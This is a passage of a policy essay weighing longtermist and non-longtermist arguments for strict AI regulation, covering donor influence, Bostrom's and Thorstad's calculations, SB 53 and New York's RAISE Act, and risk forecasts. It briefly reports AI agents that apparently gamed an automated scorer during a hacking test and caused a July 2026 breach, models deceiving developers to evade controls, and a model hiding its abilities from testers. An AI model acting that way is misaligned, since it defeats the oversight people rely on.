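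Balance is harder to enforce than openness. A committee with members from OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and RAND would include companies and their critics, but probably nobody who doubts that AI will soon become extremely powerful. An agency that wanted balance on that question would have to look for specialists who take no money from the companies or the donors.

Federal law bars executive branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or an outside employer. An official who owned Anthropic shares would usually have to sell them or recuse themselves from decisions about the company. Congress has its own, looser rules for staff. A fellow whose donor owns Anthropic shares is in a different position, because the fellow's salary does not rise with the share price.

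Extending recusal to a funder's investments would keep many fellows from working on almost every bill on frontier models, which is the work offices want them for. A foundation could solve the problem more simply by selling its shares in AI companies and buying a broad mix of others. This would require no new law, and the fellows could keep working on AI. The foundation might give up some profit, but it would have a much better answer to people like Bass.

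Public funding addresses dependence on donors and the power of a few grantmakers, two problems that the other remedies mostly leave alone. Congress could pay for fellows itself, at little cost, and choose the candidates. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) calls lasting funding from outside the industry the most useful structural change for independent monitoring of AI. But it also suggests starting with philanthropic money, which would leave the monitors dependent on the same donors until a government took over. Government money would bring political control, as when British ministers dropped bias from the topics their institute studies.

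These remedies would do little about election spending. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* protects independent political spending by companies and other groups, so Congress cannot simply cap it. Congress could require nonprofits that spend money on elections to name their large donors, which would affect both Public First and the affiliates of Leading the Future.

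## The longtermist argument for strict rules and its disputed premises

Disclosure would show who pays for the case for strict AI rules, but not whether the case is sound. The version that critics most distrust is the longtermist one, which counts all the people who will never live if humanity dies out. It has five premises:

1. Future people count as much as people alive today.
2. There may be vastly many of them.
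3. Value adds up across people, so two good lives are worth twice as much as one, and it is a loss if a good life never begins.
4. People should choose the option with the highest expected value (each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, then added together).
5. Action now can lower the risk of extinction.

If all five premises are true, even a very small cut in the risk is worth an enormous amount. The argument for strict AI laws also assumes that they would lower the risk rather than raise it.

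### Bostrom's 100 million lives

The best-known calculation comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It builds on a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history, which might otherwise last another billion years.

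Bostrom calculated the value of a small reduction in extinction risk. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Cutting extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10^-8, is then worth 10^8, or 100 million, lives in expectation. Bostrom treats 10^16 lives as a conservative estimate. If minds can run on computers, his estimate of the possible future rises to at least 10^54 years of experience.

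On the same figures, the argument favours strict rules. If a ten-year ban on new AI models destroyed everything good about those ten years for a billion people, the loss would be ten billion years of life, or 100 million lives, which equals the value of lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. A real ban would do far less harm, so on these numbers it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by even that much.

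Bostrom did not propose such a ban in the article. He offered avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb, and described his assumptions about value as a simple case he wasn't trying to defend. But his list of policy implications included a moral case that reducing existential risk is "strictly more important than any other global public good".

### Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism

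Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the fullest defence of the argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as starting about 100 years from now.

They compare ways of spending $100. Bed nets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000, and $100 would lower it by at least one in a trillion. The table gives the results for three estimates of the number of future people.

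| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion lives | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate, only AI safety spending beats bed nets. It also has the least evidence behind it, since Greaves and MacAskill concede having no hard data on what it achieves. They defend the figure by arguing that the numbers needed to reverse the result would be unreasonable, but admit that this is contentious.

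The argument also depends on how neglected the problem is. In 2021 Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, according to Greaves and MacAskill, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than 30 times as much in 2026. That is still a tiny part of the world economy, but an additional $100 probably achieves less now than it did in 2021.

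Their conclusion covers how a society or a philanthropist should spend money and how a graduate should choose a career. They call it "possible, but far from obvious" that far-future effects also dominate government policy decisions within a single field. Anyone who cites them in support of a particular AI law goes beyond their conclusion.

### Discounting the future

Economists often give future benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the next few centuries carry nearly all the weight in Bostrom's billion years. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument.

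Longtermists reply that almost no moral philosopher thinks a person's suffering matters less merely because it happens later. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed that the discount for time alone should be zero. Some philosophers allow people to care more about their contemporaries than about distant descendants, as parents care more about their own children. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this preference could outweigh such large numbers of future people.

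### Whether the unborn can lose anything

Bostrom's calculation counts it as a loss when people never come into existence. Many people find this odd, because nobody is there to suffer the loss. On a person-affecting view, how much a person's welfare matters morally depends on whether that person exists now or will exist whatever anyone decides. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

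Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* illustrates the difference with a donor who has $4,500. A malaria charity would use it to save a child, who would live another 70 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative would use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If humanity's survival would lead to 10^17 good lives of 70 years each, that gift adds 700 years of life in expectation, ten times as many as saving the child. On a person-affecting view, the donor may save the child, because the child exists and nearly all of the others may never exist.

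Extinction would still be a catastrophe on this view, because it would kill about eight billion people. But the reduction in risk that Bostrom describes would be worth about 80 of their lives, rather than 100 million future ones.

Person-affecting views have awkward consequences of their own. Suppose a couple can have either a healthy child or a different child who will be ill all their life. On some versions of the view, the couple may choose either, because neither child exists yet and neither could complain that the other choice would have been better for them. Climate policy raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious policy changes which people are born. Greaves and MacAskill argue that any theory that gives those people no claim on us must be wrong. Thornley adds a more technical objection, using imagined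 cases in which one person splits into two to argue that person-affecting views either face much the same problems as their rivals or stop being person-affecting in any real sense.

A popular compromise is the asymmetry. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) defines it as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but need not create good ones. Some critics say it makes extinction attractive, because some future people would surely be miserable and, on this view, the happiness of the rest would not make up for it.

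Mogensen argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the critics are mistaken, because adding something neutral to something bad need not make the total bad. Suppose one person has a welfare of 5. Adding a second person with a welfare of 1 is neutral, so the result is no worse. Giving both people a welfare of 4 would then be an improvement. The final outcome is therefore no worse than the first, even though the first person has lost something. The neutral addition has cancelled a harm, and such additions can cancel benefits in the same way. So someone who accepts the asymmetry does not have to welcome extinction, but may struggle to say that survival is better.

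Greaves and MacAskill largely avoid this dispute by pointing out that an AI catastrophe need not leave the future unpopulated. An AI system that seized power might fill the galaxy with other minds, and a dictator might use AI to stay in control for as long as civilisation lasts. In both cases a huge population would exist anyway, and what we do now affects how well its members live. This is a good reply, but it changes which rules the argument supports. Someone whose main fear is a permanent dictatorship should worry about who controls advanced AI, including governments, and might oppose a strict licensing system that left very few people in control of it.

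### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose a rescuer can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers such gambles when the prize is big enough, and many consider fanaticism a reason to reject a theory. Bostrom himself has argued against fanaticism in decisions about one's own interests.

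It is hard to avoid letting tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide a choice. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers a ticket worth 100 years, with the chance again reduced by only 0.1%, and so on. Every swap looks sensible, since the prize grows tenfold and the chance barely falls. After 50,000 swaps the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

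Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risky choices has to accept one of three things:

- A sure benefit, however large, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a bigger one.
- At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- One option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

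They think the first two are implausible and do not recommend the third. Accepting the first also means preferring any chance at all of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit.

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) accepts the gamble. He argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Mock jurors, for example, were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. He also argues that the alternatives are worse. If value has an upper limit, for instance, the benefit of saving lives today could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, because their happiness would already count toward the limit. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examined this line of argument, and Wilkinson has since defended it against Russell's objections, but the dispute is still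 open.

The case for AI rules may not depend on settling the dispute over fanaticism, the charge that longtermists let tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. Greaves and MacAskill point out that people wear helmets and seat belts to avoid risks of about one in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. They think $1 billion spent on AI safety would have a much better chance than that of preventing a catastrophe. The charge is more serious against a single donor, whose $10,000 might change the odds by one in ten billion, than against a government. It is also serious against anyone who defends a rule using Bostrom's figure of a one in 100 million reduction in risk. Advocates who think a rule would cut the risk by a whole percentage point can ignore the charge, but they need evidence that the rule would reduce the risk that much.

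### Why a dangerous future is worth less

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson argues that those who reject longtermism on moral grounds face severe theoretical problems, and suggests that they would do better to dispute its factual assumptions. The philosopher David Thorstad does this in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts longtermists' moral assumptions for the sake of argument and asks what follows if humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, not just this one.

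If the risk is 20% per century, close to what some prominent longtermists estimate for this century, then humanity, if it survives this century, has an 80% chance of surviving the next one and a 64% chance of surviving the next two. Counting this century as one, the expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ..., or five centuries. With Bostrom's billion people, that is five billion lives rather than 10^16, so cutting this century's risk by one in 100 million is worth 50 lives.

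| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Value of Bostrom's cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^16 | 100 million lives |
| 0.1% | 10^12 | 10,000 lives |
| 1% | 10^11 | 1,000 lives |
| 20% | 5 billion | 50 lives |

Surviving the present brings a smaller gain when the future is more dangerous. People who want strict AI rules usually emphasise how great the danger is, but in Thorstad's model, greater danger weakens the longtermist case for those rules. In the bottom row, the gain is no larger than the value of the same cut in risk to people alive today.

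Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% a century now but falls to 0.1% after two centuries, reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century.

He doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety soon. Humanity may grow wiser, but hardly enough to make extinction hundreds of times less likely. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology could create dangers faster than the spending removes them. Mars colonies would protect people from an asteroid, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

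However, some people who fear AI also think that a safe superintelligence could manage all the other risks and end the dangerous period. Thorstad sets aside this argument, the most important one here, in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one article. If it is right, the longtermist case for careful AI development survives his objection, but the case then depends on a forecast about what superintelligence would do, which is at least as speculative as the danger itself.

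A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post criticising Thorstad, complains that Thorstad doesn't allow enough for uncertainty about which model is right. The complaint has some merit, since even a 1% chance that later centuries will be safe would make Bostrom's cut in risk worth about a million lives. But nearly all of that value comes from a future that probably won't happen, which brings back the worry about fanaticism.

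Thorstad adds that the population may shrink, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). In one projection that extends today's low birth rates, only about 30 billion people are still to be born, which would reduce the value of Bostrom's cut in risk to 300 lives. The projection leaves out digital minds, and no one can predict birth rates a thousand years ahead, but it is based on more evidence than the assumption that people will keep the planet full for a billion years.

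Thorstad also shows that lowering one risk achieves less when others remain. A study of biological threats had estimated that preparing for them would cost between $18 and $50 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20% total risk of extinction per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. The same reasoning applies to AI rules, since humanity could avoid an AI catastrophe and still die out in a pandemic.

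### Rules that might make things worse

Greaves and MacAskill consider the objection that nobody can tell which actions will help the far future. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve it might have spread Christianity by force, and would probably never have thought of supporting science. They reply that people can still act on their best estimates, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good.

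That reply is more convincing for research than for law. A failed research project usually wastes money, while a strict rule could push AI development towards less careful companies or countries, or backfire as Laufer and colleagues described. If a rule is almost as likely to raise the risk of extinction as to lower it, the expected losses offset most of the expected gain of 100 million lives. The remainder depends on a small difference between two probabilities that nobody can measure, and if the rule is slightly more likely to do harm, Bostrom's numbers count just as heavily against it.

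### What funders and advocates have said in print

The argument is easy to find in material meant to recruit people. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, tells readers in *The case for reducing existential risks* that "our first priority should be to survive". In his newspaper essay *The Case for Longtermism*, MacAskill asks readers to imagine living the life of every human who has ever existed, one after another. Greaves and MacAskill also name groups in their paper whose AI policy work they consider useful, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. A researcher from one of these two groups helped write the EU's code, and both work on questions that officials face now.

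Funders' documents about AI policy have been less explicit about longtermism. Open Philanthropy's papers on its fellowship mentioned AI's long-term effects and global catastrophic risks, but a person can care about both without giving moral weight to people who have not yet been born.

Advocates of particular rules mostly talk about dangers to people alive now. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by casualties and damage, and Amodei's case for slowing down was about what AI agents might do within months. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which frighten people who have never heard of longtermism. So the longtermist argument has probably done more to direct donors' money and graduates' careers than to justify rules in public. It could still influence public debate without being stated there, since forum posts that Weiss-Blatt collected show that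 some leaders preferred discretion.

### Remote possibilities and present claims

The political objection is that numbers this large can outweigh any claim that living people make. *against longtermism* (2020), a blog post about an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, objects that longtermism lets people ignore the effects of their actions over the next 100 or even 1,000 years. In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill deny that near-term benefits are small, and their main comparison excludes options that do net harm in the near future. A strict rule that harmed living people more than it helped them would therefore need a further argument.

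The objection still applies when two good causes compete. Suppose legislators have time for only one of two bills. The first would protect ten million people from discrimination by AI systems, and the second has a one-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction. On Bostrom's figures, the second takes priority however strong the evidence for the first. AlgorithmWatch was objecting to this kind of reasoning when it complained about very large hypothetical numbers. The EU code's drafters gave a legal reason for making the assessment of discrimination risks optional, and nobody has shown that such a calculation decided the matter.

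Longtermists can answer that politics already has the opposite bias. Future people cannot vote, lobby or sue, so living people can easily leave them with the harms of today's decisions. Most voters accept some version of this argument when governments protect forests or bury nuclear waste. But someone has to speak for future people, and nobody can ask them whether they agree. In practice, the spokespeople would be the donors and experts whose influence is in dispute. Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

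The disagreement also affects what counts as capture. When a donor-funded group secures a longer delay in new AI models than a well-informed public would accept, that is capture if "the public" means only people alive today. If it also includes people born over the next billion years, the delay might serve the public well, even if almost every living voter opposed it.

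## Whether strict rules can be justified without longtermism

An AI catastrophe that wiped out humanity would kill everyone alive at the time, and most people would pay something to avoid that even without considering later generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base their case for prevention on this alone. They write mainly for longtermists, but tell them to keep the longtermist argument out of government budgets because it justifies too much spending. Taken seriously, it could lead governments to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, which no democracy would accept for long.

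### Putting a price on a small risk of death

American agencies already put a dollar value on small risks of death when they set road or pollution rules. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation put it at $11.8 million in 2021.

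If we count only the 330 million Americans alive today and value each life at a round $10 million, a measure that lowered everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one in a thousand would save 330,000 lives on average, worth $3.3 trillion. If it lowered the chance by only one in a million, it would be worth $3.3 billion.

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and assume that over a decade it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at only $7 million, then discount the total at 7% a year as if all of it arrived after ten years. The benefits still come to $646 billion, while the package costs less than $400 billion. About four-fifths of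 the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefits to them alone exceed the cost.

The argument is weakest in its estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to picture a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This makes the claim easier to imagine but adds no evidence for it. Their figures for the risk itself come mainly from Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century. Readers who distrust the donor-funded network will notice that its members supplied some of the most important numbers.

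The calculation is also a poor guide to AI rules. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, at most $10 billion is for research on AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. They do not estimate the cost of a licensing law, though they accept that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of cures and better products.

Legal writers also disagree about whether a life should have the same price when the risk is tiny. The judge Richard Posner valued each life at only $50,000 when he weighed the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the same danger, objected that a life is worth the same however likely its loss, and went back to $5 million. At Posner's price, cutting the risk by one in a million would be worth $16.5 million to Americans instead of $3.3 billion.

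Shulman and Thornley take seriously the worry that longtermists with "imperfectly accountable power" might use it to burden people alive today for the sake of future generations. They want longtermists to commit to supporting only what cost-benefit analysis justifies, plus whatever citizens would willingly pay to help future people. If each American would pay $5, that would add $1.65 billion a year. The commitment is reasonable but hard to enforce, because a longtermist who wants a stricter rule can keep to it by estimating the danger at 5% instead of 1%.

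### People who never agreed to the risk

Cost-benefit analysis is still consequentialist, since it evaluates a rule by its results. Other arguments for strict rules start from what people owe one another.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can say no, but AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. On this view, the companies could be wronging people even if the gamble is good on average, much as a surgeon wrongs a patient by operating without permission. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism but now calls it "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI, since the people in danger include "you and me".

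He also sees the main difficulty with consent. If anyone could veto a risky project, almost no large project would go ahead, but without a veto some people will bear risks they never accepted. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. AI groups spent more than $100 million on the 2026 midterms, but the elections hardly met that standard because few voters put AI among their main concerns. Collective consent could also count against strict rules, since donors could not use it to justify slowing development if a well-informed majority voted to speed it up.

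In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Substack writer Nicholas Decker argues that people who hold such rights-based views can hardly oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy. Building it only creates a risk that people may die, and people impose that risk on one another all the time, for example by driving. But drivers mostly share the risks and benefits of driving with the people they endanger. They also need a licence and insurance, so the comparison is a better argument against a ban than against regulation.

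Someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that the risk adds up if every new model is allowed 2%. After 35 releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Since several companies release models, no single company can keep the total risk within a limit, which is a good reason for a public rule whatever the limit is.

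Human rights law offers a more formal version of the argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life creates an international obligation to regulate AI. Several human rights treaties protect this right, and the paper treats it as the source of the other rights. It adds that AI may sometimes be the best way to advance rights, for instance in controlling disease, so the right to life can also weigh against a ban. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse points out that the appeal to rights depends on disputed philosophical answers about what counts as harm, who holds rights and what makes consent meaningful. Still, far more governments have signed treaties protecting the right to life than have endorsed anything like longtermism.

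Liability law rests on the simpler duty to pay for the damage one causes. In 1868 England's highest court held a mill owner responsible after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, even though he had not been careless. By the same principle, a company whose AI agents damage a stranger's business should pay, however useful the agents are to everyone else. Many developers could not pay for a catastrophe, so this duty also supports compulsory insurance, and safety rules for harms too large for anyone to repair.

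The most demanding argument appeals to precaution. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats total and permanent harm as infinite. Any chance of it then outweighs every finite benefit, and cost-benefit analysis no longer works. But the harm is infinite only because of "the value placed on a future that ceases to exist", so the argument depends on the premise that non-longtermists wanted to avoid. It also gives no guidance if AI might prevent a different catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, because permitting AI and banning it would both carry a chance of infinite harm.

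A milder kind of precaution puts the burden of proof on developers. Häggström wants them to show convincingly, before they release a model, that the risk is small. Drug companies already have to do something similar for new medicines. This approach doesn't rely on infinite numbers, but it needs a test that a safe model could pass.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The laws on frontier models count disasters much smaller than extinction as catastrophic. New York's RAISE Act originally had a higher threshold than it has now, as two summaries by the law firm DWT show, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

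| Rule | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act before its 2026 amendments | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | No number, but the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market |

California's bill also initially set its threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Fifty deaths is about the toll of a small airliner crash, and extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people.

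In both states, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gave expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Both laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government. The drafters probably would not have made that exception if their main fear had been that rulers might use AI to stay in power forever.

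SB 53 begins with 16 findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They mention hacking, biological attacks, loss of control, public trust, competition and the wish to spare smaller companies. None mentions later generations, and the only future danger they describe is that smaller companies' models may one day become risky too. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, made an ordinary argument for a safety law when he asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags.

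The EU's reasons are broader but equally concerned with the present. Recital 110, part of the AI Act's official explanation, lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to public health, security and democratic processes. The Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, comes closest to longtermism where it states that a risk is more likely to be systemic if its effects are hard or impossible to reverse. But irreversibility is not a requirement, and people alive today also have reason to fear permanent damage.

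The Code includes "non-human welfare" among the examples of risks that companies must draw on when they list what their models might do. A company has to act on this item only if it finds a systemic risk of that kind. EU law has recognised animals as sentient beings for years, so the item need not reflect effective altruism, though many effective altruists also care about animals and a Trump adviser has accused them of putting shrimp before families.

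A legislator who rejected all the longtermist premises could have voted for every clause quoted here. Some of the drafters may have been thinking about the far future, but a law's text cannot show why its drafters wanted it.

The thresholds may even be too high to cover the incidents so far. No one has reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage from the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face. SB 53 requires companies to report an incident if it involves death, injury or the harm that the law calls catastrophic. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and lawyers could argue about whether the exception covered the agents' behaviour.

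### How far the estimates can be trusted

A legislator who cares only about living people has to know roughly how likely a catastrophe is in their lifetimes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and asked them to persuade each other. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, a gap that months of discussion barely narrowed.

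In the same tournament, specialists and superforecasters disagreed even more about biological dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used their forecasts to estimate each person's extra yearly risk of dying because of new biological technology. The estimate based on the specialists' forecasts was 0.0385%, 18 times the one based on the superforecasters'. The specialists may know more about the danger, but self-selection could also explain part of the difference.

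A larger and more recent exercise gave far higher figures, though for smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. If governments and companies took no extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The figure for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. With practical precautions in place, five risks still had a chance above 10%, including environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The list therefore includes concerns that some critics say a focus on catastrophe crowds out.

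If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. The real combined figure should be lower, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits at least two of them. The definition of catastrophe is also very uneven, since it includes both more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses. At $10 million per life, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. Some experts may have had a market crash in mind and others a pandemic.

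Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below the 10% threshold. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study, which makes it harder to dismiss as the work of the usual AI-risk donors.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. An astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can check their skill at predicting very rare events, because usually nothing happens, whether the forecast was 1% or 0.01%.

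Shulman and Thornley concede that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently, but argue that an estimate need not be accurate if it only has to exceed some low value. They add that forecasters have underestimated AI. By June 2022, AI systems' scores on two of four standard tests were outside the range that forecasters had thought 90% likely ten months earlier.

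A government that declines to estimate the risk and leaves AI unregulated is still acting as if the risk were low enough to ignore. But the argument that even a low risk justifies regulation works only for cheap rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for expensive rules, where the difference between a 0.38% and a 3% risk can decide whether a rule is worth having.

The July hack is better evidence than any survey for the kind of harm the state laws describe. Before the hack, someone could have dismissed the idea of AI agents carrying out a cyberattack without their developer's knowledge as speculative. The hack is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and people stopped them. A legislator could reasonably conclude that a billion-dollar incident had become more likely and remain unsure about the risk of extinction.

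### Reporting duties, licences and halts

The less a rule costs, the less certainty is needed to justify it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. Suppose that eight companies each spend $10 million a year on the reports and safety plans it requires, or $80 million in total. The law would pay for itself if it prevented one $1 billion disaster every 12 years. People can find that plausible without having a view on extinction, though it assumes that the reports lead someone to act.

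If a licensing law slowed AI so much that the United States lost 1% of a $30 trillion economy, or $300 billion a year, it would have to prevent 300 such disasters a year to justify the loss. Its supporters therefore have to appeal to the risk of something far worse. The table shows what share of the yearly extinction risk each rule would have to remove to be worth its cost, counting only Americans alive today at $10 million each. Each risk estimate is spread evenly over the years it covers. The table also treats Ord's figure as if every existential catastrophe killed everyone, which overstates the deaths.

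| Estimate of the risk from AI | Risk per year | Share the $80 million rule must remove | Share the $300 billion rule must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05% | More than all of it |
| AI specialists, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 0.006% | 23% |
| Ord, 10% in a century | 1 in 950 | 0.002% | 9% |

The reporting rule would be worthwhile on all three estimates even if it reduced the risk only slightly. The expensive rule would not be worthwhile on the superforecasters' figure even if it removed all the risk, but on Ord's figure it would need to remove only about a tenth. So people who agree that only people alive now matter, and who put the same price on a life, can still reach opposite conclusions about licences because they trust different forecasters.

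Delay could lead to deaths as well as lost output. If AI would lead to medicines that save 30,000 Americans a year, a one-year delay would also cost $300 billion at the same value per life. Supporters of strict rules who count the lives a rule might save must also count those that might be lost to delay. Scientific research in general involves the same trade-off. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* finds that biological dangers would have to be about four times as large as the specialists expected, or 77 times as large as the superforecasters expected, to cancel out the benefits of further research. That result is about biology, but it is a reason not to assume that a frightening technology must do more harm than good.

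Strict rules also give someone power. The amended RAISE Act lets New York's financial regulator make whatever further rules it needs, a broader power than California gave its own agency. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to how much authority an earlier version gave the executive branch. This is a modest worry for a law that mainly requires reports. Anyone hoping to capture a regulator would have much more to gain from an office that could decide which companies may build advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those developers' safeguards.

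A regulator will also make mistakes. If two of every 100 new models were dangerous, a test that caught 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly failed 10% of the safe ones would block about 12 models, ten of them safe. It would still miss a dangerous model in about one of every five batches of 100. Häggström thinks real tests may be worse than this, because no one can try every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers. He sees this as a reason not to release such models. Unreliable tests are also a serious problem for licensing, because the agency would be issuing licences more or less by guesswork.

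Reporting duties have a similar problem. The AI Alliance (2025) told New York's legislators that developers could not foresee every use of their models, and that the RAISE Act would hurt open models most. It also predicted "layers of busy work" that would distract companies from finding real risks, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor’s desk*. The group's members include companies with an interest in lighter rules, and it was writing about a stricter version than the one that will take effect, but its point about busy work is fair. Still, a bad report does less harm than a wrongly refused licence, which could end a company. The report wastes some money and staff time, and a legislature can change the form the next year.

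A halt requires stronger assumptions than any other strict rule. It gives up more benefits than licensing does because it stops safe models along with dangerous ones. A one-year halt would give people a year of safety, but it would lower the risk permanently only if researchers used the time to make later models safer and developers in other countries did not move ahead. Someone who supports a halt on cost-benefit grounds therefore has to believe that the danger is high and that the pause would be productive.

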